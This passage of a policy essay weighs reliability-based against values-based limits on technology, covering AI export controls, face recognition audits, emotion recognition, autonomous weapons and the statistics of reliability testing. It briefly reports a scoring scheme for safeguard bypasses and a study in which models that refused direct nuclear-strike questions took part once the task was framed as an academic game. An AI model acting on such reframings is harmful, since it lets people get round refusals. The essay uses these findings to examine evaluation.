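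The restriction ended after a technical repair, as a reliability-based restriction should, but Anthropic had to negotiate the repair without a published standard. It has since proposed scoring each bypass by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easy it is to turn into an attack and how easy it is to discover. Officials could set a threshold on this scale, but they would still have to decide what score justified withdrawing a model.

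### Is access to a model an export?

The order also stretched the meaning of "export". A person who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not a copy of the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS advised in three opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had the power to control it.

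The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory with enough access could reproduce some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Harvard Law Review found this reply weak, because the regulations do not treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the program's source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

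The order affected other developers too. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, and received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that such requests are voluntary in name only, although a presidential order of 2 June disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the administration wrote a framework for reviewing new models but had not published it by mid-October. Developers cannot prepare for a private standard by testing their models against it before release, as they can with a public threshold.

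### China's draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban some exports and require licences for others. The commerce ministry's stated aims include "preventing misuse and abuse" and keeping AI under human control (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

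The draft relies heavily on numbers. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, a large model's core technology would need a licence if the model met any one of three conditions:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the world's ten most capable models.

The ranking condition cannot become outdated as a fixed threshold can, because it changes with the technology. But it depends on who does the ranking, and a model could stop needing a licence from one month to the next even if the model hasn't changed.

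The thresholds for AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, make reliability a reason for control. One covers technology that lets an agent split a job into at least 20 steps with 80% accuracy and complete at least 90% of them. Another covers agents that can use at least 200 outside software tools and choose the right one at least 90% of the time. If an agent made too many mistakes to meet these thresholds, its developer would not need a licence on these grounds.

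One proposed ban would cover only agents that both reach a set level of performance and are made specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, national defence or core government work. It would not cover a highly capable shopping assistant or a weak agent made for the army.

AsiaOne reports in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) that the draft would not cover access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. This is almost the reverse of the American order, which cut off remote users even though they never received the model. The draft also exempts technology that developers have already made public. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds 2 trillion parameters, but 荣 expects that the controls will not cover its open version. Khawam notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that developers lose control of a model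 once they publish its weights.

These exemptions fit the aim of keeping valuable technology in Chinese hands better than the stated aim of preventing misuse, since a criminal can misuse a model through an app or a free download. The draft also covers 12 solar power technologies, which have little to do with misuse. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts on the need to prevent "the outflow of core technologies". 荣 links the draft to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and agreed to be bought by Meta before Chinese regulators blocked the sale. A threshold can therefore support an economic purpose as easily as a safety purpose.

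### What a private developer can copy

A government can enforce an end-use rule by refusing a licence, requiring the buyer to sign a statement about where an item will go and how it will be used, or sending inspectors to see whether the item is where the buyer said it would be. American officials make more than a thousand such checks in a typical year. If a foreign government blocks one, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can restrict further exports to the buyer. Exporters who break the rules can be sent to prison.

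A developer has only weaker versions of these powers. Its usage policy resembles a buyer's statement, and its closest substitute for an inspection is monitoring, where the customer's network allows it. It can cut off a customer or sue, but it cannot prosecute anyone. It may also know little about its users. At the time of the June order, Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign.

Export controls are also designed for sales in which the government making the rules is not the buyer. When the Pentagon buys an AI model, the US government is the end user, and no export official has to approve the sale or inspect how the Pentagon uses the model. Anthropic was trying to impose an end-use rule on the US government, which normally enforces such rules on others.

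## What happens to each kind when the technology improves?

Export thresholds go out of date as ordinary products get faster. A reliability-based restriction should also end once the technology is good enough, while a values-based one should stay. In practice, someone has to decide that the system is good enough, and a company can give up a moral position at any time. Face recognition is the best test of what actually happens, because researchers have measured its errors for years and several companies restricted it for different reasons.

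### How much face recognition improved

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that classifies faces as male or female. This differs from face recognition, which matches a face to an identity, but the results shaped the debate about both. Two standard sets of test photographs showed mostly lighter-skinned people (79.6% and 86.2%), so software could score well on average and still fail on darker-skinned people.

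Buolamwini and Gebru assembled photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and grouped them by skin type and gender. They then tested how well products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese service Face++ identified each person's gender. Each product misclassified at least a fifth of the darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

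Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. They published these error rates for darker-skinned women in *Actionable Auditing* (2019):

| | First audit | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies in the first audit released better versions within months. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, did about as badly as those three had at first.

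In 2019, NIST, the US standards agency, tested face recognition software on 18.27 million images. It found that false positives, in which the software matches images of two different people, were often 10 to more than 100 times as common in some demographic groups as in others.

Face recognition is now much better. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a presentation on NIST's tests, described "broad durable gains". Current algorithms could find a 2004 portrait of Grother in a gallery with 12 million other people, using a later photograph of him in full profile. But error rates still differ between groups. At one fixed setting, an algorithm wrongly matched pairs of young men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Better photographs would not remove such gaps, because false positive rates vary between groups even when image quality is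 good, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

Small error rates add up when a police camera compares a passer-by with everyone on a watch list. Suppose the list includes 500 men of the passer-by's age group and country of birth, and the system compares him with each of them at that setting. His chance of at least one false match would be about 2% if he was born in Poland and 28% if he was born in Ghana. The police could choose a stricter setting, but would then miss more of the people they were looking for.

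Street cameras also produce worse images than passport offices do. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* explains that accuracy is much lower, and harder to measure, when people are not cooperating with the camera. It counts at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. An algorithm that works well enough to unlock a phone can therefore still be unfit for choosing whom to arrest.

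### Axon's restriction on police cameras

Axon, the dominant American supplier of police body cameras, set up an outside ethics board in 2018. A coalition of civil rights groups immediately asked the board to declare live face recognition on these cameras "categorically unethical", according to Biometric Update's *Police body camera maker Axon weighs implementation of real time facial recognition*. According to EPIC (2018), one of the groups, the coalition's letter argued that live face recognition would chill free speech and association, an objection that would apply even if the technology made no errors.

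In the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board objected to face recognition on body cameras mainly because the technology was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use." It required far greater accuracy and equal performance across races, genders and other groups before it would decide whether the use could ever be justified. It also warned that even an accurate system would make it easier for governments to learn which doctors people visit and which meetings they attend. The restriction was therefore based on both reliability and values.

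Axon accepted the advice. Its chief executive, Rick Smith, cited "serious ethical concerns" as well as technological limitations, according to *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019), an AFP report. The board expected to revisit the question periodically but set no date or maximum error rate. In 2022, eight of its members resigned over Axon's work on a Taser-armed drone, so they could no longer judge whether the prerequisites had been met.

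In December 2025, Axon began testing face recognition on body cameras with police in Edmonton, Canada. Smith (2025), in *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, wrote that the technology had become "significantly more accurate" and that oversight was clearer. He described the 2019 decision as "not yet" and the trial as research, not a product launch. He promised human review of every match and a very low tolerance for misidentification, but published no error rates or pass mark for the trial.

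Axon also acknowledged that distance, lighting and camera angle can reduce accuracy more for darker-skinned people, according to *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*, an Associated Press report in the Daily Herald. This is hard to reconcile with the board's requirement of equal performance.

The trial was cautious. About 50 officers wore the cameras, which operated only in daylight and searched a watch list of about 7,000 people. Officers did not learn of matches while on patrol, so a false match could not lead to an arrest on the spot. Trained reviewers checked the results later. Barry Friedman, the former chair of Axon's board, said that "a pilot is a great idea" but that he first wanted evidence of improvement, public debate, and independent vetting.

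Friedman's complaint is fair, though a field trial is the only way to learn how the software performs on real officers' cameras in a Canadian winter. Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial* reports that a fault stopped the matching for a week, and that Essex Police in England had temporarily paused their use of the same supplier's software after a warning of possible demographic bias. The Edmonton police were expected to publish a report before going further. Alberta's privacy commissioner was still reviewing the project in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026).

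The moral objection remained. EFF, a digital rights group, called the trial an "alarming development in government surveillance" because the technology could let officers instantly identify anyone they pass. Greater accuracy makes this concern more serious. The board had promised to consider the moral question once the technical prerequisites were met, but Axon went ahead without publicly settling either the technical or the moral question.

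### What IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did

Three larger companies restricted face recognition within a few days in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that IBM no longer offered general-purpose face recognition and opposed the use of any company's technology for mass surveillance or racial profiling. Amazon barred the police from using its Rekognition software for a year, to give Congress time to pass rules. Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

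Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in May 2021, and Microsoft's 2025 code of conduct still forbade face recognition by or for state and local police. Both companies were waiting for a law. Neither had promised to lift its ban when accuracy improved, so customers could not cite better test results as a reason to do so.

IBM kept its moral objection but interpreted it narrowly enough to resume matching faces for the police. In 2023, The Verge reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract with the British government for a system to match faces and fingerprints for the police and immigration services. IBM replied that the system was neither general-purpose face recognition nor mass surveillance.

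These cases fit the claim that values-based restrictions last longer, but commercial interest explains them almost as well. Police forces are Axon's main customers, whereas Amazon and Microsoft earn most of their money elsewhere and would lose little revenue by giving up police contracts. Motorola Solutions, which competes with Axon for police customers, told the Associated Press that its ethical principles had kept it from using body cameras to identify people proactively, but it did not rule out doing so later.

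### Emotion recognition

Face recognition can be checked against a correct answer, because two photographs either show the same person or do not. Software that infers emotions from faces has no such standard. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett and colleagues (2019) reviewed the research and found that people scowl only about 30% of the time when angry, and also scowl for other reasons. A program that detected scowls perfectly could therefore still be wrong about whether someone is angry.

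Microsoft withdrew emotion inference from its face analysis service in June 2022 and gave existing customers a year to stop using it. The company cited the lack of scientific consensus on what "emotions" are, the difficulty of generalising from expressions across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns. A more accurate camera would not resolve the scientific objections. Researchers would first have to agree on what the software should measure, and then show that it can be inferred from faces.

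The EU AI Act goes further in workplaces and educational institutions, where Article 5(1)(f) has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Recital 44 gives two grounds for the ban. One is doubt about the science, including the systems' "limited reliability". The other is that employers and schools have power over the people they would monitor, who could be treated badly as a result.

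The scope of the ban suggests that legislators cared more about the imbalance of power than about reliability. Emotion recognition is no more reliable in a shop than in an office, yet the Act generally permits it in shops, subject to rules for high-risk systems. The Act also allows it at work for safety reasons, where a mistake could injure someone. Legislators worried mainly about reliability would be unlikely to have made that exception.

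Better science would therefore remove the first ground and strengthen the second. An employer who could tell exactly which workers were bored or resentful would have more power over them than one whose program guessed. Supporters could still defend the ban, but they would lose the argument that the systems do not work, which is probably easier to make to people who do not share their values. Article 112 requires the European Commission to consider once a year whether the list of prohibited practices, including this ban, needs amending.

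### Autonomous weapons: errors or principle?

Philosophers divide objections to fully autonomous weapons in a similar way. Contingent objections depend on faults that machines might not always have, such as mistaking a farmer for a fighter, while objections in principle would apply even to a machine that never made such mistakes. Amodei relied mainly on contingent objections.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument that the contingent objections will fail. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he compared machines with real soldiers instead of ideal ones. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10% admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. A robot feels no fear or desire for revenge, and it can hold its fire because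 it does not need to protect itself. It could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person.

Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would check each planned attack against the laws of war and block any that broke them. He did not expect it to be perfect, but he argued that if machines obeyed the law more reliably than soldiers, using them would save civilian lives. He later supported a moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The moratorium is a reliability-based restriction because it would end once machines met that standard.

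The main dispute about Arkin's proposal is whether software can apply rules that depend on context. Human Rights Watch argues that machines have difficulty telling civilians from combatants and cannot interpret the subtle clues that reveal a person's intentions. It also warns of biased algorithms, and of systems so opaque and unpredictable that it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for what they do. Better engineering could weaken most of these objections, so campaigners for a permanent ban need an additional argument.

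Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, raised a values-based objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He shared the doubts about compliance but argued that compliance might not be enough. In his view, a human being should decide whether to use lethal force and take responsibility for the life lost, because a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone. On this view, selecting a person by algorithm is an affront to his dignity even if he is a lawful target.

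Critics reply that killing in war has never been very dignified. An artillery shell cannot consider its victim, and a soldier may kill out of hatred. Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist who opposes these weapons, warned in 2019 against relying on dignity alone. Heyns's defenders can answer that a person chose where to aim the shell, but then their objection is more about who makes the decision than how the victim dies.

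In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser argued that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules cannot reproduce it. This argument is weaker against modern AI models, which learn from examples instead of following a written list. But the three philosophers also held that judgement may require moral imagination or experience, which they thought machines could not have.

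Their second argument was that a machine would not act for the right reasons, even if it made the same choices as a good soldier, or better ones. They compared it to a soldier who enlists because he wants to kill people of another race but never breaks a rule of war. Most people would still find something wrong with sending him into battle. A machine would not share his hatred, but it would also not act out of concern for justice.

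No improvement in accuracy removes this objection, but some improvements may outweigh it. Purves and his colleagues concluded that a machine's decisions would be morally deficient in at least one respect, which is compatible with benefits in others. As the technology improves, acting on a values-based objection can mean giving up much larger benefits. If autonomous weapons killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, someone who opposed them in principle would have to explain why the right motives were worth the additional deaths.

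The International Committee of the Red Cross combined both kinds of objection in its 2021 position. It called for binding rules that would:

- prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain;
- prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people;
- limit other autonomous weapons by target, duration, area and scale, and require human supervision.

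Better engineering could make a particular weapon predictable enough to fall outside the first prohibition. The second would still apply to that weapon, because it rests on ethical concerns as well as the protection of civilians. The limits in the third would mostly restrict autonomous weapons to targeting objects, such as incoming missiles, in places without civilians.

Governments have not yet chosen between these approaches. They discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In March 2026, Human Rights Watch urged them to strengthen a draft treaty that would ban and regulate autonomous weapons. Because the technology keeps improving, a treaty based only on current error rates could soon become outdated.

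### Values-based restrictions that ended

Moral restrictions can end without any change in the technology. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in 2025, citing global competition. New Orleans banned its police from using face recognition in December 2020, after a campaign about civil liberties and racial bias. In July 2022, the city council voted to let the police use it to identify suspects in violent crimes, in response to rising murders rather than a finding that the software had become fair.

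A 2019 California law banned face recognition on police body cameras until 1 January 2023, partly because of false matches and partly because constant scanning would be like requiring everyone to show identification at all times. A bill to make the ban permanent failed, and the law expired on schedule without anyone having to show that the software worked or that people no longer minded being scanned.

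Neither kind consistently outlasts the other. A reliability-based restriction loses its justification when the technology improves, while a values-based restriction is more vulnerable to elections, competition and changes of management.

### How to prevent silent expiry

A reliability-based restriction can lapse because people stop applying it, without anyone having shown that the system has become fit for use. Drafters can make this less likely by naming a test, a judge and a review date. They should also specify what happens if the date passes without a decision. California's ban ended by default, but a clause could instead keep a restriction in force until someone has run the test.

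Virginia's legislature named a test that the technology must pass. In 2021, it barred local police from using face recognition without the legislature's approval. A 2022 law then allowed certain uses if the algorithm scored at least 98% for true positives in a relevant NIST evaluation, with "minimal performance variations" across demographic groups. This is far more specific than Axon's promise, but a true positive rate measures how often the software finds the right person, not how often it picks out the wrong one. The law also doesn't define "minimal". Virginia uses NIST's evaluations as a pass-fail test, although Grother stresses that they are not certification.

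A stronger clause for body cameras might forbid face matching until an independent laboratory had tested it on footage from such cameras, by day and by night. The clause would limit false matches per thousand searches for every demographic group, not only on average. The city council would pick the laboratory, publish the results and review the restriction every two years. The vendor could ask for a test at any time, so the council could not prolong the restriction by never arranging one.

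A mixed restriction should have a separate clause for its moral ground, with its own procedure. If Axon had done this in 2019, a successful test would have led to a public decision about surveillance before the cameras went into use. Customers would also have known from the start that passing the test was necessary but not sufficient.

Anthropic's restriction on autonomous weapons had no test for lifting it, no designated judge and no review date. Neither side would have been a neutral judge, since the Department wanted an unrestricted model and Anthropic could have kept raising the standard. An independent laboratory with security clearance could have tested Claude against a threshold that both sides had accepted in advance. A pass would have to apply only to the version of Claude and the type of weapon tested.

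## What evidence does each kind of restriction need?

A laboratory that tested Claude against an agreed error rate would have to run enough trials to show that a good result was unlikely to be due to chance. Statisticians can calculate how many trials that takes, and the number is large for rare errors. A moral objection needs other support, such as legal rights, professional standards and consistent reasoning.

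### How many trials reliability takes

If a system fails in a fraction p of its uses and trials are independent, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n trials without a failure. This rate, called the 95% upper bound, is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A system with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every trial.

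After 300 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. A system that failed once in 30,000 trials could therefore have a failure rate as high as 1 in 6,300. The table shows how many trials a test needs to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 if it allows some failures. The last column gives the chance of passing for a system that is twice as good as required, with a true rate of 1 in 20,000.

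| Failures allowed | Trials needed | Chance that the better system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 32% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 39% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 57% |

A short test therefore rejects most systems that should pass. Testers must also choose the number of trials in advance. If they plan 30,000 trials and extend the test to 47,400 only when they see one failure, a system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 gets a second chance, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

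Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report. American roads then had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars had no higher a death rate, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so the same fleet could complete the equivalent test for injuries in about two months.

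Showing that a system is unfit can take far fewer trials than showing that it is fit. If a system's failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of any failure in 500 trials would be just under 5%. One failure in a planned run of 500 would therefore be enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the system missed the 1-in-10,000 standard.

### Where the calculation breaks down

The 3/n rule applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose a weapon operates in snow on 1% of its missions and fails on one in 50 of those. Failures in snow alone give it an overall failure rate of 1 in 5,000, twice the limit in the example, but 30,000 trials in dry weather would not reveal the problem. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) therefore recommends tests that concentrate on the riskiest conditions, which random trials may rarely include. These tests find faults faster,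 but testers must know how often each condition occurs in use to turn the results into an expected failure rate.

Trials may also not be independent. A model that handles a scenario once will probably handle it again, so 1,000 repetitions of one scenario provide much less evidence than 1,000 different scenarios. Failures in the field can cluster too. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. Waymo's rate seemed to fall slightly over two years when events were treated as independent. But its monthly counts varied about twice as much as they would if events were independent, and after allowing for this, the researchers could not distinguish the trend from zero.

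An average failure rate is much less informative when an enemy is trying to cause failures. For example, a certain painted pattern might make a targeting system mistake a tank for an ambulance. The pattern might never appear in a million random images, but an enemy who discovers it could paint it on every tank. Testers therefore need skilled people to search for such weaknesses. Even if they find none, an enemy with more time or a better idea may still succeed.

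Replacing the model creates another problem, because the old trials tested a system that is no longer in use. Pan and colleagues warn that evidence can also become outdated when someone changes the prompt or the software tools around the model. Testers can rerun old scenarios automatically, but if the developer has trained the new version on them, a good result is little evidence of how the model will handle unfamiliar scenarios.

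Safety engineers do not rely on trials alone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that this target is met would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error, by the 3/n rule. Aircraft engineers also analyse how each component can fail and add backups. This is harder with a language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical parameters that lack separate, known functions.

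### What tests of frontier models have found

Two AI agents can have the same average accuracy but differ in how consistently they behave. Suppose each succeeds in 80% of its runs. One always completes the same four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth. The other completes each task in four runs out of five. A user can learn to keep the predictable agent away from the task it fails, but the erratic one may fail at any task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of successful runs, and then average the scores. The predictable agent gets 1 and the erratic one gets 0.36.

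Researchers tested 15 models, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer service tasks. Each model attempted each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially across two years of releases, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. Models often failed tasks they had completed in another run, and some did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. However, newer models judged their own chances of success more accurately and broke fewer rules.

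These results support a general doubt about leaving AI agents unsupervised, though developers have since released stronger models. The tasks did not involve weapons or an adversary, and there were too few of them to measure rare errors. Even success in all 825 runs of the assistant tasks would have shown only that a model's failure rate was below about 1 in 275, assuming that repeated runs were independent.

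Simulated crises come closer to military decisions. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in a nuclear crisis. They did launch strategic nuclear attacks, but rarely. They sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure.

*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a consistency test of nine models. Each model plays a country with nuclear weapons in a dispute with a country that has none, and chooses a level of pressure from 0 (pass) to 10 (nuclear launch). The researchers changed only the language of the game, which should make no difference to a reliable adviser. Several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented the decision as a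 move in an academic game. A model's refusal in one test is therefore weak evidence about what it will do when someone describes the task differently.

Experts disagree about the right move in a nuclear crisis, so these games show a model's tendencies but not its error rate. They also do not test whether a model can tell a soldier from a civilian.

Anthropic said that frontier models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but it stated in its March complaint that it had never tested Claude for that use. The general evidence supports a weaker claim, that nobody had publicly shown Claude to be fit for such weapons. To support the stronger claim, Anthropic needed to name an acceptable error rate and show that Claude's was higher. If Claude was as unreliable as Amodei believed, a few hundred realistic simulated trials might have been enough to show this.

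### Reliable compared with what?

Kalra and Paddock could compare self-driving cars with human drivers because the United States records both road deaths and miles driven. Armies seldom have equivalent figures. Friendly fire caused about a quarter of American deaths in action in the 1991 Gulf War, but this is a share of deaths, not an error rate. To calculate how often soldiers choose wrong targets, an army would also have to count all their decisions, including decisions not to fire.

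Researchers can measure a human baseline in a simulation. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the actions they chose. Those models are now old, and experts' agreement with a choice would not prove that it was right.

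Whether a system seems reliable enough can also depend on what it is compared with. A weapon may look reliable compared with a frightened soldier but unreliable compared with a soldier who uses the same AI model for advice. Showing a small improvement over people takes much more evidence than showing a low failure rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take billions of miles of driving to prove that self-driving cars are 20% safer than human drivers.

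Soldiers and drones can pose different risks even when their error rates are equal. A thousand drones running the same model may all make the same mistake, whereas soldiers may make different ones. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together.

### The Pentagon's own standard

The Department of War already has a procedure for approving autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic tests against "adaptive adversaries" and more tests after a system changes. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before operational use. A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or environment can require a new approval. The directive addresses three of the 3/n rule's weaknesses: test conditions unlike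 those of real use, enemies who adapt, and systems that change after testing.

However, it sets no maximum error rate. It calls for designers to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". Emil Michael held that post when he negotiated with Anthropic for the Department, so he was well placed to propose the threshold that Anthropic had failed to supply.

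Scharre (2023), of the think tank CNAS, noted that the directive used to require tests that would "ensure" proper performance but now requires only "sufficient confidence". The new wording is weaker but more accurate, since no number of trials can guarantee performance. It would be more useful if it specified how much confidence is sufficient.

Supervised weapons that defend bases against objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review, and the deputy secretary can waive it when there is an urgent military need. As of March 2019, no weapon had been required to undergo the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still described the Department as largely unforthcoming about how it applied the policy,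 so outsiders cannot tell what error rate the reviewers would accept. Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive also does not require a person to approve each attack.

The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Department to update it within 90 days and review it every year. A week later, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to Hegseth raising concerns about any revision that would shorten testing. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

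### Why an error threshold is a value judgement

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand stronger evidence that a drug is free of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one.

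The 95% confidence level in the 3/n rule is a choice of this kind. Someone more worried about approving a bad weapon might want 99% confidence, which would take about 46,000 trials without a failure instead of 30,000.

People can also agree on a weapon's error rate but disagree about whether to use it. Suppose two officials accept that, in every 1,000 attacks, a drone would kill the wrong person once and save four soldiers' lives. One official considers a wrongful killing three times as bad as a soldier's death, so she weighs a harm of three against a benefit of four and approves the drone. Her colleague considers it ten times as bad and refuses, and more trials could not settle their disagreement.

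Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner had anticipated this reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability must first accept that the figure is correct. Even if Jeffrey was right, the value judgement would only move from the scientist to the official who approves the weapon.

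Every reliability-based restriction depends partly on values, because someone must decide how many errors are tolerable. Once both sides accept a threshold, however, trials can settle whether the restriction is justified, which they can't do for a values-based restriction. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude helps it measure errors, but doesn't give it special authority to set the threshold.

### What can support a moral objection

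Legal rights are the most familiar support for a values-based restriction. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's phone location records, partly because these records reveal so much about private life. The ruling supports Amodei's concern about combining scattered data, but it does not settle the dispute because the Court did not decide whether the government may buy similar data. A developer that wants more protection than the law gives must explain why the reasons behind an existing right apply to the new case.

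Professional codes can show that an objection is more than one executive's opinion. The American Medical Association forbids doctors from taking part in executions, even legal ones. In its code, the Association for Computing Machinery tells computing professionals to respect privacy. But a profession can be mistaken or protect its own interests, and a general duty to respect privacy does not specify which government searches are wrong.

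Public deliberation tests whether people other than those who raised an objection share it. In 2020, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, brought together 50 members of the public to question experts and discuss face recognition and similar technologies. The participants called for stronger regulation and independent oversight. Such a group can raise considerations that the developer missed, although its conclusions depend partly on who takes part and which experts they hear.

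A developer should also treat like cases alike. Michael applied this test when he accused Anthropic of a double standard over data collection. Anthropic could answer that a government, unlike a company, can imprison people, but protecting only Americans from mass surveillance would be harder to defend. A government has more power over its own citizens and can use surveillance to weaken their control over the government, but foreigners also have an interest in privacy. Unexplained inconsistency is a good reason to doubt a principle, though someone can also apply a bad principle consistently.

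Moral objections can also depend on facts. If a developer objects to surveillance on the grounds that it discourages people from reading about controversial subjects, researchers can check whether it does. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after the 2013 revelations about American surveillance. This supports a factual premise of the objection, but people must still decide how much the lost freedom matters compared with any gain in security.

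### Who has to prove what?

A private seller can usually refuse a use without proving anything in court, but it may still have to persuade its customer. When there is little evidence, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. After 100 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could plausibly be from zero to 3%. That range is too wide to establish whether the rate is below 1 in 10,000, so the restriction stays if the buyer must prove that it is and is lifted if the seller must prove that it is higher.

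For a reliability-based restriction, the person who wants to use the system should normally have to show that it is reliable, because other people will suffer if it fails. The FDA requires this for medical devices, and Directive 3000.09 does much the same for weapons by requiring evidence before they enter use. Anthropic could have cited the Department's own rule and asked for evidence that Claude was fit for use. However, a good system must be able to meet the standard, or a seller could keep the restriction forever by demanding more trials.

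With a values-based restriction, who bears the burden of proof depends on whose freedom people start from. Someone who starts from the customer's freedom to use a product lawfully will ask Anthropic to justify its limit, while someone who starts from citizens' privacy will ask the government to justify surveillance, as American courts generally do when police search a home without a warrant. The people under surveillance have no part in the contract negotiations, which is a good reason to put the burden on the government.

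Neither Anthropic nor the Department can design a good test alone, because Anthropic knows Claude's weaknesses and the Department knows its missions and enemies. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) recommend that states keep their own capacity to check suppliers' claims and publish what they expect, including acceptable error rates and test procedures. A contract can then specify what the supplier must prove.

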